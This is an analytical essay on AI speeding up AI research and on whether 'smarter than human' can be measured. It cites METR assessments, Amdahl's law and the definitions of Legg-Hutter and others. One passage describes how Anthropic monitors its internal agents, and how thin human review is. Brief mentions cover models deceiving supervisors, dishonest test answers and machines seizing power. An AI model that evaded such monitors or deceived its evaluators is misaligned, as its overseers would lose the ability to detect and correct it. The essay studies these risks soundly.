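On those figures, agents put in about three-quarters of all the hours worked. But an agent's hour may produce much more or much less than a researcher's. People also stepped in at least once on more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

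### Why a large share can bring a small speed-up

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI then does 80 percent of the work 10 times as fast while people do the rest at their old speed. The AI's part now takes 8 days and the people's part still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI took no time, the project would still take 20 days, which is only five times as fast.

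In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Programmers call this Amdahl's law. It gives the following results.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
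| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | no limit |

The share in the formula must be a share of the time the work used to take. Anthropic's 80 percent can't be used because it is a share of lines of code, and engineers also spend time planning, reviewing and waiting for results. The 26 percent may not be a share of time either. If it were, and Claude did that part instantly, the company would work only about a third faster, plus whatever it gained from tasks where Claude assists.

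The same arithmetic makes people's share of the work depend on how we measure it. In the 28-day project, people do 20 percent of the original work, but that work takes 20 of the 28 days, or 71 percent of the time. As the machines get faster, people do no more work than before, but their work takes up a larger share of the time. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of its researchers' effort. Anthropic has already seen this happen with code review, which became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code for people to read.

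Amdahl's law assumes that the tasks stay the same, but a company can change them. When Sumner had Claude rewrite Bun, he couldn't check every line himself, so he relied on tests. That mostly removed the slowest human task, which was reviewing the code. A company can't remove the wait for a training run as easily.

### Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's progress

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Less than two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the scores of the company's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Both findings can be true, because METR thought that AI accounted for only about 80 percent of the acceleration. The increase in speed was 90 percent, and 80 percent of that is 72 percent, so AI on its own would have made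 progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is a large effect but less than a doubling.

METR also used newer data. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

The estimate is rough. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and the figure falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

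Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. By Amdahl's law, if the staff did work 12 times as fast and the company's progress only doubled, their work was only about 55 percent of what had been holding progress back. The staff may instead have overestimated their gains. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

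Anthropic has committed to an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, but nobody can measure the acceleration well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, had warned in *When AI Builds AI* that the existing evidence was not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that almost all of that evidence came from what companies chose to release.

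### Experiments on developers and researchers

A 2025 trial by METR gives good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, on large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use it. After the trial, they still believed AI had cut the time by 20 percent.

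A task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119 with AI, and the programmers thought it had taken 80. They overestimated their own speed by a factor of about 1.5. The slowdown is out of date, since they had tools from early 2025 and probably weren't yet good at using them, but the misjudgment may have outlasted it. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor when they reported a fourfold gain in March 2026, the real gain was about 2.7-fold, though nobody knows whether the two groups made the same error.

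METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited programmers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include no change, so AI may not have saved either group any time.

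But METR thought that both figures were probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those are likely to be the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. METR concluded that it had to redesign the experiment. It had become hard to find programmers who would work without AI long enough to provide a comparison.

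Research involves more than quickly completing a task that somebody has already chosen. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents had to do the research themselves. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two papers are far too few to give a failure rate, and researchers may judge harshly anyone who answers their question differently. Still, the agents were able to write and run the code, so the failures had some other cause.

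AI agents did much better in Anthropic's own experiment in April 2026. Anthropic gave them the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied, which was how to get a strong model to learn well from a weak one's mistaken answers. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97 percent, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. However, their method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

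In Anthropic's experiment, people picked the problem and wrote the scoring signal, so the agents could tell after each attempt whether they were closer to a solution. For an open-ended question in a research paper, someone has to judge whether a result is interesting and whether the evidence for it is strong enough, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents judged badly.

AI models have quickly overtaken people on tasks with a simple score. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so no company could speed up its real training runs nearly as much. But the comparison between model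 and researcher is fair, and the model is better than people at this task, at least when they have only one working day.

### Whether people and machines together beat machines alone

If AI agents are better than people at some parts of research and worse at others, the two working together should do better than either alone. Chess players were among the first to test this. In 1998 Kasparov arranged a match in which he and the grandmaster Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer during play. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov (2010) explained in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

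In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. The chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Several grandmasters entered with powerful machines, but two American amateurs won using three computers at once. They were especially good at directing their computers to analyze the right positions deeply. Garry Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine can matter more than the strength of either the player or the computer.

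Teams of people and computers were clearly the strongest chess players for only a decade or two after Deep Blue. In a large freestyle event in 2014, they still scored 53.5 points to 42 for computers alone. But chess programs kept improving until there was very little left for a person to correct. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think about each move, nearly all games at the top level now end in draws. That may be because the players add almost nothing, or because the programs already play so close to perfectly that nobody could add anything.

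Outside chess, a person working with a machine can do worse than the machine alone, even when the person still has something useful to add. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

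People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. For identifying birds in photographs, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 percent. Overruling the AI improves the team's result when the person is right and worsens it when the AI is right. The bird experts had a good way of knowing when to overrule it, but people who could hardly tell a fake review from a real one did not.

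All of those experiments came before the current generation of models, so their averages are now mainly of historical interest, but the same difficulty has continued with better models. In late 2023, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose patients from written case reports. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent, only slightly more than the 74 percent scored by doctors who couldn't, even though GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

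Anthropic has run something like this test on its own researchers. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, were judged better 51 percent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 percent.

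Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher did badly, which made it easier for the models to do better. When it tried 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a good one, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher who always followed the AI's advice would have avoided many detours but also thrown away many good ideas. To follow the advice only when it helped, he would have to know when he was about to go wrong, which people usually don't.

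### Whether people's part will last

Anthropic considers the objection that people still do the most important part, choosing the problems. Without the judgment to choose them, Claude would be a capable assistant that couldn't drive AI progress by itself. The rejected papers and the 20 percent figure support this view.

The company replies that AI rarely advances through great insights. Ideas like the transformer come years apart, and in between people mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. The company also argues that "research taste" may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, just as they learned to explain why a joke is funny. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is some evidence for that, but the rise is small and the test favors the models.

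The first reply is stronger, but it shows only that people might direct much more research than before. That would still be a collaboration, with people doing a small part of the work, as the commenter predicted in 2008. Only the second reply implies that machines would design their successors without people.

How soon that could happen is very hard to estimate from the automation index, because it covers such a short period. Suppose Claude led 1 percent of Anthropic's research in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. If the share rises in a straight line, it will be about 51 percent in February 2027. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve instead, slowly at the start and end and quickly in the middle. A standard curve of that kind through the same two points gives about 92 percent. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, passes on an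 extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

Both curves assume that the last tasks are no harder to hand over than the first, but companies naturally hand over the easy ones first. The curves also track AL4, where a person still supervises. The share at AL5 was zero in August, so there is no trend to extend. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and wasn't confident.

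If full automation comes, sophiesdad will have been partly right, since machines will then do all the designing. But people will have been involved for longer than sophiesdad expected, and people and machines working together will have built the machines that take over. Models built that way are already superhuman at tasks such as speeding up a training program.

People who take part in the work can notice a problem and stop it, but companies have a reason to remove them when they are the bottleneck. In the 28-day project, making the AI twice as fast saves 4 days, while halving the time people take saves 10. Much of what people do is checking, so checking is an obvious place to save time. A company that believed its competitors were cutting human review would be under pressure to do the same.

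People already see very little of what the agents do. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterward and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Anthropic warns that the rare faults in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control. People at the company would see such a fault in the agents' work only if it was in one of the roughly 50 transcripts the monitoring software passed on to them each week.

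## Whether "smarter than human" can be defined and measured

Claude is better than a skilled researcher at speeding up a small training program, but the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers rejected its answers to their research questions. To say whether it is smarter than a researcher, people have to decide how much each task counts and which researcher they mean. One commenter in the 2008 exchange objected to all talk of machines surpassing human intelligence because nobody had made these decisions. If there is no good way to make them, the claim that people will never design a machine smarter than themselves may be too vague to be true or false.

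### Many abilities and no agreed weights

Kevin Kelly doubted that people could create minds greater than their own, and in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) he argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence isn't a single quantity like loudness. He challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and a calculator is better than any person at arithmetic. Kelly concluded that each mind is a bundle of many abilities, and that a machine better than people at some of them is different from people rather than superior to them.

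Suppose a machine and a person take three tests, each marked out of 100. The machine scores 90, 60 and 20, and the person scores 50, 70 and 60. If the tests count equally, the person leads by 60 to 56.7. If the first test counts for half and the others a quarter each, the machine leads by 65 to 57.5. With the other two tests weighted equally, the machine leads once the first counts for more than about 38 percent, slightly above a third.

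Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the examiner divides up the subject. Suppose the first test covers arithmetic and algebra, and another examiner sets a separate test for each. If the machine scores 90 on both and the person scores 50 on both, the machine leads by 65 to 57.5 across the four equally weighted tests. Neither the machine nor the person has changed, but mathematics now counts for half of the total instead of a third.

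The examiner also has to decide whether a strength can make up for a weakness. In an ordinary average it can, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats as a basic flaw in existing measures of artificial general intelligence. The alternative it proposes is a family of averages with an adjustable setting, *p*. For *n* scores that count equally, the average is

((*x*₁^*p* + *x*₂^*p* + … + *x*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

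When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* penalize uneven scores more heavily. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero.

| Weights of the three tests | Kind of average | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Ordinary | 56.7 | 60 |
| Half on the first | Ordinary | 65 | 57.5 |
| Equal | Geometric | 47.6 | 59.4 |
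| Half on the first | Geometric | 55.8 | 56.9 |

The machine wins in only one of the four rows, but we can't determine which row to use from facts about the machine or the person. An employer has a reason to prefer the geometric mean if one serious weakness would ruin the work, but not if a colleague can take over the parts the worker does badly.

Psychologists have a partial answer to Kelly. Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence (Legg and Hutter, *Universal Intelligence*, 2007). The more strongly the scores correlate, the less it matters how we weight the tests, so a single number can be a fair summary when we compare people with each other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely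 without reference to this work.

But *g* describes a pattern among people, and machines need not follow it. Someone who can multiply ten-digit numbers mentally is probably good at other kinds of reasoning too, while a calculator can only do arithmetic. Legg and Hutter warn that a program made up only of methods for solving typical IQ questions could get a respectable score and be nearly useless for anything else. An IQ test predicts a person's other abilities because people's abilities are correlated. Researchers would have to check whether the same is true of machines before using the test to rank them among people.

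### A score over every possible task

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that doesn't depend on which abilities people happen to value. They compared many informal definitions and concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment, in their sense, is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The agent's score is

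Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's description length. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1.

An environment's weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. An environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth. If chess took 1,000 bits, playing it perfectly would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score. Deep Blue therefore scores very low, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. Legg and Hutter thought this was right, because Deep Blue would have been useless if someone had changed the rules of chess, while Kasparov would still have been a formidable player.

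They chose these weights because intelligent agents prefer simple explanations, the principle called Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal is doubtful because the razor is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't follow that simple tasks matter more than complicated ones. An accurate description of a hospital would take far more than 1,000 bits, so this measure would compare a machine with a hospital manager almost entirely on tiny games.

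Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent must be a good learner to do well in most simple environments and many complex ones, and that a good learner could learn to run a hospital. That may be true, but nobody has measured a person this way. Legg and Hutter said they didn't know how well a human would score, and suspected that some learning programs might not be far behind, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing input from the human senses. Nobody can calculate any agent's exact score either, since no program can find the description length of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

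The formula also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, which affects the length of the shortest program. Switching languages changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for programs millions of bits long. But the formula uses the length as an exponent, so a difference of 50 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a quadrillion.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the choice of language can distort the ranking. In one example, an environment gives the maximum reward forever if the agent's first action is "up", and nothing forever if it is "down". A language could make this environment so easy to describe that it carries 99.9 percent of the total weight. Any agent that starts with "up" then scores more than 0.999, and any agent that starts with "down" scores less than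 0.001, however capable it is otherwise. Leike and Hutter showed that for every agent a computer can run, even one that always does nothing, some choice of language brings its score as close as you like to the maximum. Another choice puts AIXI, the theoretical agent that Legg and Hutter's formula ranks highest, close to the bottom.

These languages are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already conceded that changing the language could change the ranking, but expected it to make little difference to highly intelligent machines if the languages were simple. They might be right. But earlier attempts to identify the most natural language failed, and requiring a language to be easy to translate into some standard one only raises the question of which standard to use. The choice is most likely to matter when each of two agents is much better than the other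 at some tasks, as people and current machines are. (Alexander's ordinal levels need no such weights, but only because they leave out speed and almost everything else that people want from a machine.)

### Measuring results in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, preferred to measure what an agent achieves. He proposed counting all the possible outcomes, then those the agent would consider at least as good as the one it got. The smaller the second number is compared with the first, the more powerful the agent. He expressed the result in bits, as Ashby did for selection, so 20 bits means hitting a target that a random choice would hit about once in a million tries.

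Suppose a school has 1,024 possible timetables and ranks them from best to worst. A deputy head who finds the fourth best has achieved 8 bits, because four timetables in 1,024, or one in 256, are at least that good. A program that finds the best one has achieved 10 bits.

Suppose somebody adds about a million absurd timetables to the list, such as ones with every lesson at midnight, so that there are 2²⁰ in total. The program now scores 20 bits and the deputy head 18, even though both found the same timetables as before. The program is still ahead by 2 bits. Bits can therefore rank two agents at the same task, but the totals depend on which options are counted as possible. That makes it hard to add up bits from different tasks, or to say that 20 bits of timetabling equal 20 bits of chess.

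The measure also depends on whose preferences we use. If the program was minimizing the school's heating bill, its result may rank very high by that goal and low by the deputy head's preferences. One reader pointed out that if the measure ignores the resources used, trying every possibility is usually the most powerful method. Yudkowsky had suggested dividing the result by those resources, which is why he called evolution stupid by human standards even though people can't yet build a butterfly. But then a machine's rank depends on how we weigh an hour of computing against an hour of a person's time. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can measure optimization exactly outside small, formal problems.

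Another reader observed that the same person could build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but perhaps only a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of optimization *processes*, since building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. His measure can be applied to a whole laboratory, including its machines, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed.

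### Being at least as good at everything

Dominance is a way to compare two agents without weights. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good at every task considered and better at one or more. In the example with three tests, neither the machine nor the person dominates. A machine that scored 90, 75 and 65 would dominate the person, and would have the higher overall score with any positive weights and any of the averages in the table. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine uses this idea, since the machine has to outdo every person at every intellectual activity.

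Kelly's essay also relies on dominance. He predicts that machines will exceed people in many ways but that no single machine will outperform people at everything they do. This prediction is clear and could turn out to be false, so he can't consistently hold that "smarter than humans" is meaningless when applied to a machine. He does show that intelligence has no agreed single scale.

He makes this prediction because he thinks every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose machine can't beat specialized ones. He compares machines that think with machines that move. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut a person, but no single machine can do everything a person's body can.

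The comparison is weaker for software, because programs are much easier to combine than cranes and sewing machines. Suppose two more programs take the three tests, one scoring 10, 80 and 30 and the other 5, 5 and 70. None of the three programs beats the person on every test. But if a fourth program passes each question to whichever of them is best at it, the combined system scores 90, 80 and 70, and does beat the person on every test. Because of trade-offs, a specialized program will probably beat a general one that uses the same resources, but both could still beat people, especially if the machine can use far more resources than a brain. A combined system may still fail at work that needs several abilities at once, such as noticing during a negotiation that the other side's figures don't add up.

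Dominance is useful only if somebody limits the list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently, there is an environment that leads up to that moment and then rewards one of them forever and the other never. Legg and Hutter describe a similar game. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for saying "Yes" and loses it for saying "No". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will have learned to say "Yes", and the man will shoot him for it. A player who missed the pattern might say "No" and live. No amount of intelligence protects a player from every such game, but nobody thinks this makes the less intelligent player smarter, so a sensible list of tasks leaves out games designed to punish good reasoning.

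Even with a sensible list of tasks, dominance often can't settle whether a machine is smarter than people. Neither dominates if the machine is better at 999 tasks and slightly worse at one. The result also depends on who writes the list, since adding one task can change the result, though everyone can at least see which task changed it.

### Definitions of general intelligence in 2025 and 2026

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics, visual processing and speed, and gives each a weight of 10 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

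GPT-5 scored the full 10 points in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none in storing new long-term memories, so different weights would change its total a great deal. If memory storage counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32 percent. If mathematics and reading and writing together counted for half, it would score about 73 percent. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, so a theory that treated memory as one ability would also have given a different score.

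Two conclusions don't depend on the exact weights. GPT-5 scored below a well-educated adult on these tests unless we ignore eight of the ten abilities. It also did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten and better on seven, so no choice of weights puts GPT-4 ahead. But the 57 percent score is now out of date, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and later models are much stronger. The method also can't measure how far a machine exceeds people, because reaching an adult's level in an ability already earns full marks. A machine that did arithmetic a billion times faster than any adult would get no extra credit.

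*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this definition with specifying exactly which people it means, but criticizes it for leaving open whether a machine qualifies if it performs well only when somebody prompts it. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the machine had reached AGI.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejected the idea of general intelligence on a podcast in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. As evidence, he said "we suck" at chess because we can't remember and explore enough lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis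 accepted that any real system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all.

A few weeks later, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argued that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. They also criticized each of the well-known definitions of AGI they reviewed. By their criteria, Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is inconsistent, because it treats human abilities as general, and Legg and Hutter's is not feasible,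 because no finite machine could do well in every computable environment.

Both sides accept the facts about chess. Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn without practical limits, and LeCun what it does in practice. Neither claim implies that a machine can't be smarter than people. If anything, LeCun's view makes it easier for a machine to be smarter, because there are more things a specialized mind does poorly. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis considered current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that both men doubted that large language models would lead to human-level intelligence. So even LeCun, who had said that general intelligence makes no sense as a concept, was willing to compare machines with people overall.

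Goldfeder and colleagues proposed a different goal, an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people can do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They think this is easier to measure, because researchers can time how fast a machine learns a new task. But the goal is close to beating humans at every task on a list of important ones, and somebody still has to decide which tasks are important. Learning speed also varies from task to task, so an overall figure requires weighting the tasks too.

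### Which humans

*The Relativity of AGI* correctly argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. Whoever compares a machine with people can solve this problem simply by specifying which people.

Whether a machine counts as smarter than humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. At least two people solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, but the average score among test-takers was 60 percent. A machine that scored 80 percent would be well above that average but would still fail puzzles that some people can solve.

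In 2025 Epoch AI asked about 40 mathematics students and experts to work in teams on 23 problems from its benchmark FrontierMath, and reported the results in *Is AI already superhuman on FrontierMath?* The average team solved 19 percent of the problems in four and a half hours. OpenAI's model o4-mini solved 22 percent, which beat the average team but fell short of the 35 percent that the teams solved together, counting every problem that at least one team solved. The model is long out of date, but any comparison with a group still has to account for the difference between the group's average and combined scores.

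Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, held that we can ask whether a machine translates better than the average bilingual person, but not whether it translates better than humans as a group, because they decide what a good translation is. They also thought that chess programs play better than any person but not better than humanity as a whole, because people keep building stronger programs. They made the same argument about Go: since people built AlphaGo Zero, which easily beat AlphaGo, humanity must have knowledge of Go that AlphaGo lacked.

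That doesn't follow, because DeepMind's researchers knew a better way to train a program, not better moves, which AlphaGo Zero found by playing. Maguire and colleagues credit humanity for every machine it builds, so by their standard no such machine could ever surpass humanity. This problem led Chalmers to keep his baseline at current human standards. But Maguire and colleagues' standard does point to the important question of whether people can still improve on the best machine. If machines designed their successors without human help, better Go programs would no longer be evidence of human knowledge.

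The same problem arises on a smaller scale when people can use AI. Suppose an engineer scores 60 on a task, a machine scores 80, and the engineer working with the machine scores 85. The machine is better than the engineer alone but worse than the two together. A year later, a new machine scores 90, which is 10 points higher than the old one but still below the 92 that the engineer scores when working with it.

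People who have the same machine can match it by submitting its answer unchanged, so it can beat them only if they make its work worse. They often do, as with the fake hotel reviews. A baseline that includes the latest AI therefore measures whether people still add anything, which helps decide whether to keep them in the work. To find out whether machines have passed a given level of human ability, we need a fixed baseline, such as experts with the tools of 2020 and a set amount of time.

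### What recent scores measure

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People solve all of them. The best AI model scored 0.5 percent at the test's release, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for the model. It scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software around it, and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

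So it matters which machine we mean as well as which humans. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the fair figure for comparing models from different companies, because all the models use the same software. The 99.9 percent figure is more useful for judging what the model can do when the company that built it runs it. The choice is much like deciding whether a person taking a test may use paper. But neither score could show that GPT-6 Astra is superhuman at solving these games, because people already solve all of them. A test that people can complete can show that a machine has caught up with them, but not how far it has passed them. The foundation also said it wasn't claiming the model is AGI.

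FrontierMath Tier 4 has the opposite weakness, because it compares models with an answer key and not with people who took the same test. It is the hardest part of Epoch AI's benchmark and consists of research-level problems by professional mathematicians. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Hardly any single mathematician could do as well across so many fields, so these scores are strong but indirect evidence that the model is superhuman at this kind of problem.

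The two scores aren't exactly comparable either, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark between them. Its update addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and the later score covers 43 Tier 4 problems instead of the original 50. The corrections alone could hardly explain a rise from 5 to 97.6 percent, but with that many errors, a ten-point difference between two models would be hard to interpret.

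Maguire and colleagues raise a more general doubt about testing. They prove that no finite number of questions can establish with certainty what a program will do, because another program could give all the same answers and then fail on the next question. The same is true of people, and we still license surgeons without that certainty. If a machine correctly answers 300 questions drawn at random from the work we want it to do, we can be about 95 percent confident that it gets fewer than one in a hundred wrong. Drawing the questions at random is the harder requirement, because a benchmark contains only questions that somebody could write and mark. The machine also has to answer honestly, and METR could not assume that GPT-5.6 Sol did.

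### Whether assessments of catastrophic risk need a ranking

We can answer whether a machine outperforms people at a named task, provided that we specify which people, which tools and how much time. We can also compare them across a whole list of tasks if one does at least as well as the other on every task and better on at least one. Otherwise, there may be no single overall ranking, because it would depend on how much weight each task gets, which no measurement can determine.

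Most assessments of catastrophic risk don't need an overall ranking. Suppose the first of the three tests measures skill at breaking into computers, the second persuasion, and the third handling physical objects. With equal weights, the machine that scores 90, 60 and 20 ranks as less intelligent than the person. It may still be able to shut down a power grid, and it could pay or deceive someone into doing the physical work. A different machine could have a higher average and be much less dangerous.

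Yudkowsky argued that a discussion of global harm needs only the idea of a powerful optimization process, because a machine that people dismiss as mechanical and "not really intelligent" could still wipe them out. His argument is sound, but his measure is no easier to apply to the whole world than an overall ranking would be. In practice, researchers have to test particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software, helping someone make a pathogen, deceiving a supervisor or designing better AI. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on the last of these.

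None of these tests shows what a machine will try to do. LeCun, criticizing people who fear superintelligent machines, told the podcast that being intelligent and wanting to dominate "are two different things". But a machine with no wish to dominate could still do damage by carrying out a person's instructions or pursuing a badly chosen score.

A single number can still help with forecasting. If models that do better on one test usually do better on others, researchers can use an overall index to anticipate abilities they haven't tested yet. Cunningham and colleagues used one to estimate how strongly AI speeds up its own development. Such forecasts are least reliable for a machine with very uneven abilities, which could have a modest index and one dangerous skill.

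For judging risk, which humans a machine is compared with matters more than which scale is used to measure it. A machine that tried to seize power would face governments, companies and other machines, so it should be compared with everyone who would resist it, using the tools they would have, rather than with one unaided person. It could outdo every individual at every intellectual task and still lose to that combined opposition. A machine that helps a terrorist make a disease doesn't have to defeat anyone, so the relevant comparison is between what the terrorist can do with it and without it. Such a machine may matter a great deal even if many biologists know more than it does.
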